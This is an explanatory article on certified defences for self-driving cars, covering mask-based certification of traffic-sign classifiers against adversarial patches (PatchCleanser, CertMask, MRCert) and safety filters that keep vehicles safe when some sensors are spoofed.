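PatchCleanser, published in 2022, uses two rounds of masking. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies PatchCleanser to 32-by-32-pixel images with a 5-by-5-pixel patch. A grid of 36 masks, each 9 by 9 pixels, ensures that at least one mask completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

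Engineers certify an image only if the network labels the clean version correctly under each mask alone and under each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, and mask A hides it. The masked image is then identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the network labels it correctly and continues to do so whichever second mask the defence adds. If another mask, B, leaves the patch visible and the network gives a wrong label, adding A as the second mask hides the patch and restores the correct label. Every wrong label therefore changes under at least one second mask, unlike the correct label from A.

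The defence uses this difference to choose its answer. It outputs the label that most single masks produce, unless a minority label stays the same under every second mask, in which case it outputs that label instead. If most single masks give the correct label, no wrong label can replace it. If most give a wrong label, the correct label from mask A replaces it. The proof that the answer is correct therefore holds whatever the attacker printed.

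Road signs are difficult for this defence because a small symbol in the middle determines their meaning. A mask over the centre can hide the digits, making signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In one network with normal training, a mask near the edge caused an error rate of about 3 per cent, but the four central masks caused rates of 50 to 59 per cent. The defence could not certify any of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

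The solution was to train the network on masked signs, with extra training on masks near the centre. In a larger network, this raised the share of certified images from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent, for a patch that covers 2.4 per cent of the image. With actual patches added to the image files, the defended network classified 85.7 per cent of signs correctly. However, these patches were designed against the undefended network, so only the certified 60.0 per cent holds against every patch of that size.

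If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills the image, the permitted patch is about 9 centimetres square. Reading one sign can take 666 runs of the network, which is 6,660 runs a second at ten images a second.

### Higher certified accuracies

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures on general photographs. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that several masks cover each possible patch position. The table compares its results with PatchCleanser's on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures.

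| Defence | Images | Patch area | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 89.1% |
| CertMask | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| PatchCleanser with mask-aware training | German road signs | 2.4% | 60.0% |

The CertMask figures may not guarantee a correct label. In the main experiments, six masks cover each patch position, so at least six masked copies of a certified image give the correct label. The patch is at least partly visible in the copies made with the other masks. If all the copies agree, CertMask returns their label. If they disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if no label does.

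If one of the other copies also gives the correct label and all the rest give the same wrong one, the correct label appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the most common label is wrong. One round of masks still guarantees that a successful patch causes disagreement between copies, which is enough to raise a warning but not to show which label is correct. PatchCleanser's figures are therefore the safer guide to how often a defence can guarantee the correct label.

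### Warnings and certificates on the road

A defence that only has to raise a warning can cover more images, though the car still needs a safe fallback after the warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents such a defence, called HiCert. It warns if masking part of the image changes the network's answer or if the network has low confidence in any masked copy. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, HiCert's certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy, compared with a gap of 9.1 points for the best earlier method.

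PatchCleanser's certificates are also limited because engineers issue them for clean test images with known labels. On the road, a car has no guarantee that an image is free of patches. If a patch has made the network misclassify the image, masking the patch changes the network's output, so the image fails the test for a certificate. The car therefore can't get certificates for the images where they would be most useful.

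*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for some images by using up to four masks. If the masks show signs of a patch, it searches for a mask under which the label stays the same whichever three masks it adds. If it finds one, it treats this mask as hiding the patch. In a test on ImageNet, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1 per cent of the images in which a patch 16 pixels wide (about 0.5 per cent of the image) had fooled the undefended network. With a patch 32 pixels wide (about 2 per cent of the image), it certified 24.8 per cent. PatchCURE, which is newer than PatchCleanser but of the same type, certified none of these images at either size.

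Run-time certificates could work with the earlier stop-sign proof, which requires the car to read each sign correctly at least once before it is too close to stop. The car would store only certified readings and treat every other sign as unread. However, a certificate shows only that the patch has not changed the label, so a certified label is still wrong if the network would have misread the clean sign.

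The methods described so far classify one object in a prepared image, but a car first has to find the object. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, which also uses masks and can certify that a detector will find a particular object despite a patch meant to hide it. ObjectSeeker certified 10 to 40 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its performance on clean images fell by about 1 per cent.

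The area limit excludes many of the attacks on signs. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers, while the road sign defence assumes one square patch. The ring that Ji and colleagues put around the edge of a sign is too large for any one of the defence's masks to cover. Posters and projected light can cover the whole sign. Defences against two patches exist, but Zhou and colleagues report that two leading methods could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each about 4.6 per cent of the image.

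### A limit on the number of hostile sensors

Suppose five sensors measure the distance to an obstacle 30 metres away. Three work correctly and report 29.8, 30.1 and 30.3 metres. An attacker controls the other two and makes them report 80 and 90 metres. The average is 52 metres, which could cause a crash, but the median is 30.3 metres.

The attacker cannot do much better with other numbers. If both false readings are very low, the median is 29.8 metres, and if one is low and one is high, it is 30.1. With two false readings out of five, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest readings. If every honest reading is within γ of the true distance, so is the median, however wrong the false readings are, and this holds even for a hiding attack.

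With a third hostile sensor, the attacker controls a majority and can set the median to any value. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies controllers in mobile phone networks, says that this kind of safety guarantee "fails discontinuously".

A vehicle's sensors usually measure different things, so a proof must consider what each one measures as well as how many there are. Control theorists call a system observable if its sensor readings over time determine its full state. A car's position readings over time also determine its speed, but speedometer readings alone don't determine its position. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after losing any s sensors.

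*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that when s sensors are compromised and the others have no noise, the exact state can be recovered if and only if the system remains observable after the loss of any 2s sensors.

The number is 2s because two states, X and Y, might both fit the same readings, each on the assumption that a different group of s sensors is compromised. The two groups contain at most 2s sensors in total, and all the others fit both X and Y. If those others are always enough to determine the state, X and Y must be the same. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to make two different states look equally plausible. With four distance sensors, for example, two could read 30 metres and two 50 metres, and the readings would not show which pair was compromised.

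Five distance sensors meet the condition for s = 2, since any one of them alone gives the distance. A car with three position sensors and two speed sensors meets it only for s = 1, because removing four sensors could remove all three position sensors.

### Safety filters for hostile sensors

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers how to control a system when an attack leaves several states plausible. In its model, the attacker knows the whole system, including the defence, and can set the readings of up to s sensors to any values. The filter checks every combination of sensors that could be uncompromised and finds the states that fit their readings. It then chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition for all of those states.

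The simulated vehicle had two sensors for each of four quantities: its position and speed along two axes. The attacker controlled three of the eight sensors and used them to report a false trajectory that obeyed the laws of motion. The filter found four plausible states and could not determine which was real. It still kept the vehicle inside the safe set because each command was safe for all four states.

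The number of combinations grows quickly. Three compromised sensors out of eight give 56 combinations, and six out of 20 give 38,760. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) reduces the computation by using a simpler condition that is still sufficient for safety.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to uncompromised sensors with bounded noise, so each plausible state becomes a small region. The team tested the method in simulation and on a real drone, using a simplified model of the drone's horizontal flight. Under a sensor attack, the real drone behaved unsafely without the filter and safely with it.

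The theorem assumes that there is always a command that is safe for every plausible state. Tan and colleagues write that this is hard to verify in general, and that under some attacks no command can remove the risk. For example, if one plausible state puts an obstacle just ahead and another puts a vehicle close behind, both braking and continuing may be unsafe. When their filter found no suitable command, the drone received an order to stop and hover, a fallback that a car on a motorway does not have. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends this filtering approach to nonlinear systems.

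### Which attacks each assumption covers

| Assumption | Who could justify it | Attacks on signs | Attacks on lidar | Attacks on cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel or measurement changes by at most ε | Engineers, for weak disturbances; hardly anyone, for a deliberate attack | Only very faint changes | Only tiny shifts in distance | Only very faint changes |
| One patch of limited area | Road inspectors, in part | One small sticker | None | A small local mark, but not blur, stripes or darkening |
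| At most s hostile sensors | The vehicle's designer | Only if enough sources unaffected by the patch also identify the sign | A laser aimed at one lidar | A lamp or tape that affects one camera |

Road sign inspectors can remove large patches but cannot prevent them from appearing between inspections. A vehicle's designer has more control, because the designer chooses how many sensors the vehicle has, how they work and how far apart they are. Tests could show, for example, that one laser can reach only one of the vehicle's lidars at a time.

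The difficulty is deciding what counts as one hostile sensor. If five cameras look at the same altered sign, all five may report the wrong label, even though nobody has tampered with them. The object that Cao and colleagues designed to fool both a camera and a lidar makes two kinds of sensor hostile at once. Engineers therefore have to count the sensors that a single attack can affect.

A high sensor count can also be misleading. Waymo's robotaxi has 23 sensors in total, counting cameras, lidars and radars, but they cover different directions and distances. To outvote two hostile sensors, at least five have to observe the same pedestrian, and each has to be accurate enough to be useful alone.

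All these proofs still need a bound for ordinary errors. GUARDIAN assumes a largest error e on unaltered images, a certified label is correct only if the network reads the clean sign correctly, and Tan and colleagues assume a limit on the noise of honest sensors. Tests in ordinary traffic are better evidence for these bounds than for a γ that has to hold under attack, because these bounds cover only unaltered inputs. But an attacker can choose when to attack, and might wait for a foggy night when the honest sensors are least accurate. A bound that holds on 95 per cent of all drives could fail on most drives in fog, so engineers need a separate bound for each condition in which an attack could happen.
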